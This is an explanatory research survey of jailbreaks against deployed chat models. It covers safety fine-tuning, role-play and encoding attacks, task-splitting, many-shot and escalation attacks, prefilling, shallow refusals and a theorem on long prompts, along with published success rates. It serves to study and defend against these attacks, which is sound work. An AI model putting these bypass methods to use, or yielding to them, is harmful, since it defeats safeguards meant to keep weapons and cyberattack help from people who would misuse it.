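# Jailbreaks of deployed language models as evidence about safety training and AI risk

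## What safety fine-tuning is and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of using an AI model that gets it to do something its developer's safeguards were meant to prevent. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies sell them as chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models to decline certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and add further checks around them. Users, researchers and government testers keep getting past these safeguards. How much that matters for AI risk depends on which safeguard failed and what the person gained by getting past it.

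### How a model learns to refuse

A developer begins with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The developer trains the network on text, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. After each wrong guess, the training procedure adjusts the parameters a little. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

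Pretraining teaches a network to predict text, and the result is called a base model. To predict text about chemistry, virology or breaking into computers well, the network has to learn some of each subject. Nothing in pretraining marks any of this knowledge as off limits. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it might follow a dangerous question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

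Developers can try to remove dangerous material from the data before training starts. Filtering works better for removing a broad domain of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour, but the datasets are huge, the filters make mistakes, and whether a document is harmful often depends on context. Filtering can also make a model less useful, since a model without knowledge of software flaws is a poor assistant for programmers. So developers also train models to resist misuse even when they possess potentially dangerous knowledge (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

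NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the steps of that training using an early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, as its example. People first write ideal answers to a modest number of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. Next, people compare alternative answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The chat model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers now have an AI model make some of the comparisons, using written principles.

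The same process produces refusals. If the ideal answer to a question about nerve agents is a polite refusal, and raters prefer that refusal to a helpful reply, the model becomes more likely to decline similar questions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. The model keeps most of its knowledge of chemistry but learns from examples to respond differently to some requests. Bengio and colleagues point out how hard it is to specify the wanted behaviour precisely enough for a model to show it across all real uses. Developers address the remaining failures with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks themselves and train the model to refuse those too. They need examples of a failure to train against it, so they lag behind anyone who finds a new one.

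### What else stands in the way

A chat product is more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Most of the remaining safeguards are in the parts of the system outside the models.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, which requires records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the reason the company keeps customer data for 30 days when people use Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. When monitoring turns up a malicious user, the developer can close the account. Access rules determine who can use a model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share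 one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.1 versions, with Mythos 5.1 going only to vetted partners in fields like cybersecurity and the life sciences.

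A trained refusal and a classifier's block can look the same to a user, and Anthropic notes that users experience some of its blocks as the model refusing. The model generates a trained refusal from the same parameters as all its other text, so a user can rephrase, argue, or continue the conversation and hope for a different reply. A block comes from outside the model, which might otherwise have answered. In Fable 5's case, the product tells the user about the block and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model.

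A technique that defeats either the model's refusals or the classifier therefore leaves the other in place. Days after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it. Anthropic replied, in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that nearly all language models have long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their conversational refusals, and that its own strongest protections are in the separate classifiers. Anthropic was judging its own product, on evidence that outsiders could only partly see. But the distinction between refusals and classifiers is real, and a screenshot of a compliant answer seldom shows which safeguard failed.

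### Three conditions

A jailbreak occurs when a user seeks behaviour that the developer meant the safeguards to prevent, and uses a technique that obtains it. The user need not intend harm. A tester who does this with the developer's permission, a practice called red-teaming, is still jailbreaking the model.

A more formal version appears in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. It starts from a harmful request $P_{harm}$ that the safety-trained model $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to get a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, and the model returns an answer $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if

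$$Judge(R, P_{harm}) = true,$$

that is, if a judge finds that the answer fulfils the intent of the original request. The judge never looks at $P_j$. Suppose an attacker wraps a question about explosives in a request for a short story, and the model writes a charming story with no chemistry in it. The model has done what $P_j$ asked and the attacker has nothing.

This definition is good for a laboratory but a little narrow for a product. It covers one request turned into one prompt, but an attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for them in separate conversations, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a jailbreaking strategy. The definition also considers only one safeguard, the model's own refusal. The three conditions allow for any technique and any safeguard.

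They also exclude some related problems. Prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks the model, causes the most confusion. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in the page to forward the user's emails. This can happen because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream, with nothing that reliably separates them. The user is the victim here and did not seek this behaviour. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, while prompt injection research assumes a malicious third party and a benign user.

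People still use the terms loosely. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. NIST separates jailbreaks from "indirect" prompt injection, which arrives through outside content, but also describes an attacker "injecting" a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues use "prompt injection" for inputs designed to circumvent a model's safeguards, which includes jailbreaks. Anyone reading a success rate for prompt injection therefore has to check whether the attacker was the user or a third party.

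Retraining a model to remove its refusals is also different from jailbreaking it, which leaves its parameters unchanged. People can retrain an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own hardware. Customers can sometimes retrain a closed model by uploading harmful examples to the developer's fine-tuning service, and Zhou and colleagues treat these customers as a separate class of attacker. Successful retraining is evidence that someone who can change the model can easily remove its refusals, but it doesn't show what someone can achieve by typing into a chat window.

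Finally, a model may have permissive rules. If a partner asks Mythos 5 to find a serious flaw in the partner's own software and it does, the partner hasn't bypassed any safeguards. Getting the same answer from Fable 5 might well require a jailbreak, although the underlying model is identical.

### Cases that strain the definition

Most chat products give the model a system prompt before each conversation, a block of standing instructions from the developer or from a business that builds on the model. Users often get models to recite it, and Pliny published what was allegedly Fable 5's. This was not a jailbreak under the three conditions, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to prevent their disclosure, so there was no safeguard to bypass. Other companies treat theirs as trade secrets, and for them a leak is a breach of confidentiality. Reciting a system prompt does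 not make a model more likely to help with a weapon, and NIST groups such leaks with attacks on privacy under the name prompt extraction.

Harmless answers on a forbidden topic are harder to classify. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets Fable 5's to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this buffer the safety margin. A user who gets an answer to a request in the margin has bypassed the classifier without obtaining anything Anthropic considered dangerous. Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether this counts as a jailbreak. Its spokesperson told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help towards high-risk activities. By the end of the same month, Anthropic was calling a bypass within the margin a "minor" jailbreak, the lowest level on a scale that continues with narrow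 harmful jailbreaks and ends with universal ones.

The wider usage is better, as long as severity is stated too. Under the strict usage, a developer can dismiss almost any finding by ruling the output harmless, and outsiders can rarely check. The drawback of the wider usage is that what counts as a jailbreak changes whenever the developer changes what is blocked. Anthropic has since redrawn Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer benign requests, so the model may now answer some questions directly that required a jailbreak at launch.

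A model may also comply with a harmful request by giving a recipe that is confident, detailed and wrong. A hurried grader will mark this as a successful jailbreak. Under the formal definition it should count as a failure, because a recipe that does not work does not fulfil the original intent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes a related proposal, that new measures of jailbreaks should focus on how useful the model still is afterwards. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks. If a technique yields many outputs and only an expert could tell which ones work, the attacker gains less because they still have to supply the expertise. The false recipe therefore shows that the trained refusal failed, but it provides almost no evidence about danger.

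The definition is hardest to apply to requests that defenders and attackers would word identically. Security staff, for example, break into their own employers' systems to test them, and may ask a model for the same help a criminal would. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and that neither is reliably visible in the text. Fable 5's classifiers are therefore meant to block all such requests until the company can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. The technique that prompted the US government's action against Fable 5 in June 2026 was similarly ambiguous. By Anthropic's account, it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which programmers routinely ask these models to do.

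Whether such a request counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer meant to block, not on the user's motive. If the product allows the request, an attacker who makes it is using the product as designed, and any fault lies in the policy. If the developer meant to block it and some phrasing gets it through, that is a jailbreak, even when the user is a defender with an honest purpose. Refusal training cannot teach a model to tell attackers from defenders when both send the same words, so developers have to separate them with access rules and identity checks.

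### Three questions to keep apart

Bengio and colleagues describe defences against misuse as successive layers: what developers do in training, the checks they add to the product, their monitoring after release, and society's capacity to resist or recover from harm. A jailbreak report may be evidence about any of these layers, and people who argue from jailbreaks often treat evidence about one layer as evidence about another.

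Whether trained refusals are reliable is a question about the model alone, namely whether it still declines when someone presses it cleverly. One person with a chat window can gather evidence on that.

The reliability of the whole product depends on everything between the user and the harmful output, including bans and monitoring that take effect only once an attack is under way. A test on the bare model leaves these out. Good evidence about whole products is scarcer. In a sample of 120 studies of AI services, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluated defences on products in actual use less than half as often as they did attacks.

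Whether society is protected when the product fails depends on what the attacker could have got elsewhere and on what other defences could prevent the model's output from leading to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several such defences. Firms that synthesise DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, multi-factor authentication stops some intruders who have a stolen password, offline backups let ransomware victims rebuild, and governments can stockpile vaccines. The report also found little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures work against harm that involves AI. A model that is easy to jailbreak may do little damage if the product has a good classifier and society has defences like these. But even a product that withstands nearly every attack could, the one time it fails, give out something for which nobody has prepared.

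## The kinds of jailbreak and the weakness each exploits

Users began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord and other sites up to December 2023. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because the sites' users had labelled them that way. The best-known, DAN, told ChatGPT to play a character who could "do anything now", and the earliest version of it in the collection dates from 8 January 2023. Later prompts claimed special developer access or invented fictional worlds with their own rules. Jailbreak prompts also grew longer over time, and on average they were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts.

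Amateurs wrote most of these jailbreak prompts. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 posted only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts so that developers would take longer to notice them.

The prompts worked well on the models of the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answered 41% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions when asked plainly, 69% on average with a jailbreak prompt, and nearly all with the best prompt. The rate without a jailbreak was high because OpenAI's rules also covered topics like legal advice and political lobbying, where the model often answered anyway.

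### Two ways for safety training to fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Much later research starts from this explanation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions, as well as to decline harmful requests. These aims seldom conflict in ordinary use. But an attacker can write a prompt where refusing would mean ignoring an instruction or breaking off a text in an unlikely way. For InstructGPT, the early OpenAI model, reinforcement learning maximised a quantity of roughly this form:

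$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(z)]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalises $\pi$ for drifting from $\pi_0$, the model before this stage, and the third rewards it for predicting pretraining text $z$ well. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the weights of these two terms. Only the first term directly rewards a new refusal, so the trade-off is part of the training. Wei and colleagues argue that a bigger model or more data won't remove it.

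Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may have learned from internet text to read an obscure code without seeing an example of refusing a request written in it. It then responds to a harmful request in that code as it would to any other.

### The main families of attack

The table groups seven families of jailbreak under these two failure modes. The dates refer to early public examples or studies, and users may have found some of the tricks earlier.

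| Family | Appeared | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and false authority | Winter 2022–23 | Competing objectives |
| Disguised or translated requests | 2023 | Mismatched generalisation |
| Splitting a task into harmless parts | 2023 | Mismatched generalisation within one prompt; neither across conversations |
| Machine-searched text | July 2023 | Fits neither well |
| Images and audio | 2023 | Mostly mismatched generalisation |
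| Long contexts full of compliant examples | April 2024 | Both |
| Gradual escalation | April 2024 | Both |

**Role-play and false authority.** Once a model is playing a character, refusing would break the role. False authority works similarly: the user claims a job or purpose that would make the request legitimate. The model cannot reliably check this claim because it receives the developer's instructions and the user's claims in the same stream of text, as Zhou and colleagues note.

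In Wei and colleagues' tests, the most effective role-play prompt from a popular sharing site got GPT-4 to comply with 75% of 32 harmful requests but never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Role-play still works on some 2026 models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran published attacks on eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Role-play and requests wrapped in structured formats had the highest success rates. Across all the attacks, the share of answers graded unsafe rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. These numbers are uncertain because the automated grader flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe in a check against human labels. Its errors may differ between attack types, so even the ranking of attacks is tentative.

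**Disguised or translated requests.** The attacker changes the form of a request but not its meaning, for instance by encoding it. One common computer encoding got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests and from Claude v1.3 on 38%. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) puts translation into languages with little training text in the same class. These attacks only work if the model can still read the request, so a model may resist one simply because it can't. Encodings now seem to be weaker on their own. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, put the success rate at 5 to 15%, but don't explain where the range comes from.

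**Splitting a task.** Splitting a harmful request within one prompt helps disguise it. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes early attacks that broke harmful content into pieces that would not individually trigger a filter, then left the model to put them together. An automated version succeeded on 34% of Wei and colleagues' requests with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude v1.3.

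Splitting a harmful task across separate conversations differs from the other kinds of jailbreak because the user combines the answers. Each answer may be harmless, and the model may have been right to give it. Better refusal training can't do much about this, however capable the model is, because no single conversation contains the harmful request.

**Machine-searched text.** A program repeatedly alters a string of text, keeping the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known version. They ran the search on models whose parameters they could read, then found that the resulting strings also worked on other models. Shida and colleagues note that the latest models resist these strings better. The general approach still works, though. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated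 attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, as the strongest known against deployed classifiers.

**Images and audio.** A model that accepts pictures can receive a request in a form that its text-based safety training may not cover. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both failure modes to such models. Some image attacks are closer to text attacks found by automated search. Chen and colleagues describe changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice but still mislead the model. Speech gives attackers another channel, and developers also have to show that refusals learned from text carry over to it. Maple and colleagues tested only text, so their results don't show whether image and audio attacks work on 2026 models.

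**Long contexts full of compliant examples.** Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a prompt containing many invented exchanges, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, could lead a model to answer one more. The attack worked better with more examples. It exploits the model's useful ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, which in this case works against refusal. If most refusal training uses short conversations, the attack probably exploits that gap too. It is less clear how well it works on 2026 models. They accept longer prompts, which leaves room for more examples, but developers have also had two years to train against the attack.

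In **gradual escalation**, the attacker starts with an innocent topic and moves towards the harmful one over several turns. Crescendo, the attack that made this method well known, succeeded more than 70% of the time in its developers' tests, according to Shida and colleagues. A defence that checks one message at a time can miss the attack, because each message looks harmless by itself.

Shida and colleagues found a related weakness in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. When they inserted harmful actions into a legitimate task already under way, the model complied 98.8% of the time. They give few details of the test, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. Maple and colleagues' benchmark uses only single prompts, so it can't show whether escalation has become harder.

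### Why patching a prompt leaves the weakness in place

After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time. The researchers then changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, and their success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

OpenAI had evidently made known prompts less effective without fixing the weakness they exploited. A patch for an exact prompt covers that wording and perhaps similar ones. If the weakness were fixed, the model would refuse the same harmful request however someone phrased it, and still answer harmless requests written in the same style.

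Patching a whole family of jailbreaks is harder, and it can have side effects. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, and none of Wei and colleagues' role-play attacks worked on it. But the model also refused a harmless request when they put it in the same role-play. It also remained vulnerable to other families, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

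The 2026 benchmark may show a similar effect. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to attack prompts than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, but the models may also have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the grader may have misread the answers. A low success rate on known attacks therefore isn't enough to show that a model responds to the harm in a request.

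Dabas et al. (2026) found in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most apparently new jailbreaks recombine a shared set of older techniques. Training a model on varied combinations of these techniques improved its resistance to attacks it hadn't been trained on.

### Why an attack on one model often works on another

Shen and colleagues found five prompts that succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People had written most of the prompts in the collection for ChatGPT, but some also worked on models from other developers. Google's PaLM2 answered 53% of the forbidden questions when asked plainly and 91% with the most effective prompt. Dolly already answered 86% without a jailbreak, so its increase to 94% shows much less about the prompt's ability to overcome refusals.

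One reason jailbreaks transfer between models is that a role-play prompt in plain English doesn't depend on the details of any one model. It can work on any model that follows instructions and has the same conflict between following them and refusing. *Foundational Challenges* (2024) describes this kind of transfer as coming "for free", but it lists why attacks transfer and how to predict when they will as open questions.

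*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) offers a more general explanation of why attacks transfer. Different models come to represent language in similar ways internally, so an attack that acts on those representations can affect many of them. In the paper's tests, attacks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than ciphers, which seem to depend more on the quirks of one model. This fits the 2023 results only partly, since the role-play prompt that worked well on GPT-4 failed completely on Claude v1.3. Similar representations may make transfer more likely, but targeted training can still stop a particular kind of attack. Maple and colleagues likewise found that attacks tuned to one model or family didn't always work on others, and they couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers.

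### How well the two-part account holds up

Wei and colleagues used the two failure modes to design new attacks. A combination of several techniques succeeded on 94% of the harmful requests with GPT-4, more than any existing jailbreak they tried. They also tested whether the attacks worked for the reasons they had given. One attack added harmless-looking rules that made a typical refusal hard to write, and it succeeded on 25% of requests with GPT-4. When they reversed the rules, it succeeded on none.

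Mismatched generalisation also implies that a more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks. The encoding attack that worked on about a third of requests with GPT-4 worked on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't understand the encoded text. The theory therefore does more than classify old attacks, although the same people proposed it, built the attacks and graded the answers.

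Mismatched generalisation is easier to apply as an explanation after an attack has worked than before. Almost any successful jailbreak shows that safety training failed to generalise to something, but to predict a failure, a researcher has to know what the training covered. Wei and colleagues couldn't see the training data behind GPT-4 or Claude, and they described their confirmation of the explanation as indirect.

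Shida and colleagues' experiment has the same problem. They reported that one technique alone worked on gpt-oss-20b in one of seven categories of harm, and that combining three worked in five. They take this as evidence of mismatched generalisation, since the model may never have trained on the combination. But they also suggest that handling several tasks at once leaves the model less capacity to reason about safety, which would produce the same result. One pair of techniques also did as well as all three.

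Studies of models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text, offer a more independent test. Researchers can find directions in these activations that track particular concepts. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Competing objectives should produce roughly this pattern, whereas a disguise that hides the harm should weaken the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress one signal or the other, and that different classes of attack fall in separate regions. Most of its experiments use two small open-weight models.

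The two failure modes probably explain how training leaves gaps better than they describe separate mechanisms inside the model. The evidence about those mechanisms is mixed. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) shows that a correction derived from one class of jailbreaks also weakens very different classes, and that effective jailbreaks tend to reduce the model's perception of harm, which points to a shared mechanism. But *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found that detectors trained on the activations from some attacks often did worse than chance on attacks outside their training data.

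Machine-searched text fits this scheme worst. The strings may be unlike anything in safety training, but they are also unlike most of pretraining, so it isn't obvious why the model should still follow the request. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) adds a third weakness, lack of robustness, for harmful requests that safety training covers, but too thinly for the model to keep refusing when the request changes slightly. It also adds a mixed class for attacks that combine weaknesses. Both additions seem sensible, but a scheme with enough classes can fit any attack while predicting very little.

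Some jailbreaks need no technique beyond persistence. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent the same requests repeatedly without changing them. A check for refusal phrases put success at 100%, a stricter automated grader at 50%, and an informal manual review at 42%. A model usually picks each word partly at random, so its refusals can be likely without being certain. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

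$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 2\%$ chance of success, 35 attempts give about an even chance of at least one success. Wei and colleagues minimised the randomness in the models' responses in their main tests to make the results more stable, so those tests could not measure how much an attacker gains by asking again.

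## Whether better training could remove the weakness

Developers have patched many jailbreaks but haven't eliminated the problem, and researchers disagree about whether they ever could. Some think present training methods teach refusal badly, so better methods might fix it. Others think any model that learns from text the way current models do will remain capable of the behaviour its developer trained against, and that more training only makes that behaviour harder to elicit.

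### Refusals a few words deep

The best evidence against present methods comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which found that safety fine-tuning mostly changes the first few words of an answer. The paper compared two small open-weight chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with their base models.

Their measure starts with a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$ to it. At position $k$, both models receive the request and the first $k-1$ tokens of the answer, and each gives a probability to every token $v$ that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities is

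$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The divergence is zero where the base model and the trained model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ. Suppose only two tokens were possible, one starting a refusal and one starting a harmful answer. If the base model gives them 10% and 90% and the trained model gives them 99% and 1%, the divergence is about 2.2.

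Across 330 harmful answers, the divergence between the trained model and the base model was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. So once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would.

The opening words of an answer also largely determine whether the model refuses. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but this rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with an apologetic refusal.

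The arithmetic of probabilities makes this shortcut easy to learn. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking the first factor alone. People writing example answers don't start to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the examples don't teach a model to do that. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it hardly ever writes a harmful opening that the reward model could penalise.

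An attacker who can write the opening of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling, gets around all of this. Anyone running an open-weight model can do it, and some developers have offered it to paying programmers as a way to steer answers. The Llama chat model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

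Shallow refusals also help explain why jailbreak strings found by automated search work, which the two failure modes explained poorly. The search usually looks for a string that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing, and the rest of the answer follows from that opening. Asking repeatedly may work for a similar reason, since random variation will sometimes produce an opening that isn't a refusal.

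The weakness was still there in November 2026. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot for FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers supplied the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%. A person typing into an ordinary chat window can't supply an opening, but anyone who downloads the model can.

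An earlier FAR.AI study gives a better idea of how general the problem is. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of opening across 50 models, using 179 harmful requests. An attacker who could try every kind succeeded on nearly all requests with most models, and bigger models were generally no more resistant. Many of the reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, produced the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused. The researchers counted these as successful attacks because the reader still gets the material.

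The crudest openings no longer work well. A generic promise to help succeeded on only 19.6% of requests, averaged over six recent models, while text imitating an internal system message succeeded on 73.7%. Developers may have trained against the obvious openings but not the others, as they did with known jailbreak prompts.

Blocking prefilling completely would not stop every jailbreak. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but prefilling worked 99.6% of the time. A published jailbreak for the model's predecessor, which requires only a user message, worked 100% of the time without any changes.

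### Why training stops near the start

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that shallow refusals result from the way language models learn, not from an accident of the training data. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest of it fairly well, so the later tokens produce little error for training to correct.

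Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. The gradient at a token's position determines how strongly training can change the model's predictions there. They show that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, this gradient is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for some constant $C$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limit is $0.14C$. But in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities were nearer 0.5, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, which is no reduction. They argue that many wordings of the same refusal share the probability, so 0.5 is high for one exact token, and they treat the measurements as support for a softer form of the claim. That seems fair, but the proof then applies to an idealised model and is only suggestive evidence about real ones.

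*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Early tokens affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions at once, while a late token contributes only to the correction at its own position. This would hold whether a model learns by imitating written answers or by reinforcement learning. If so, switching between today's training methods won't deepen refusals, although changing the training examples might.

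Training a model to keep refusing deeper into its answer may not be enough either. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and found that the model's continuation could turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusing. A model tends to continue from the most recent text in its answer, which keeps ordinary answers coherent but works against refusal wherever harmful text appears.

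*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Even deep inside a harmful answer, a model's internal activations still indicate harm, and they do so more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strongest at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn, so the researchers insert those markers mid-answer and read the activations there. The model seems to have the information it needs to stop. Present training fails to connect that information to a refusal, but this seems fixable.

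### A theorem about long prompts

The best-known formal argument that the problem is built in comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Here $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. One way to picture this is that a model learns from many kinds of writer, and $P_-$ collects the ones its developer would rather it didn't imitate. A prompt then works as evidence about which kind of writer is producing the text. After a prompt $s$, the odds on the bad component are

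$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The weight $\alpha$ is above zero.
- The components stay distinguishable. However long the prompt already is, another sentence drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of the odds by more than some fixed $\beta$ on average.
- The bad component behaves badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its expected score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$.

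Given these, Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an expected score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, for any positive $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the bad component has a prior weight of one in a million and each sentence from the attacker multiplies its odds by $e$, about 2.72, so that $\beta = 1$. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the two components become equally likely after about 14 sentences. The bad component's weight is 31% after 13 sentences, 55% after 14, and 99.8% after 20. If better safety training cut the prior weight a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker would need only about 21 sentences to make the components equally likely. Each further thousandfold cut would add about seven sentences.

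Other precautions also lengthen the attack. A protective system prompt raises the guaranteed number of sentences roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds $\log n/\beta$ sentences, or about seven for a thousand answers in the example. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more than in a single prompt.

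Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a bad component from the model, so they fine-tuned a second copy to behave badly and used that copy to generate the prompts. The chat model started behaving badly after roughly three sentences. The bad behaviours were attitudes, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration, not detailed technical help. They also estimated $\beta$ to be about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. This may mean that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text, though they leave this as a conjecture.

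### Where real models may differ

A positive $\alpha$ is hard to avoid. Shida and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, so safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. The research they cite is about reasoning ability, and they extend it to safety by analogy, but their argument is consistent with what happens when models are retrained. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six parameter updates its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Such a large change after so little training would be surprising if the model had to learn the harmful material from scratch.

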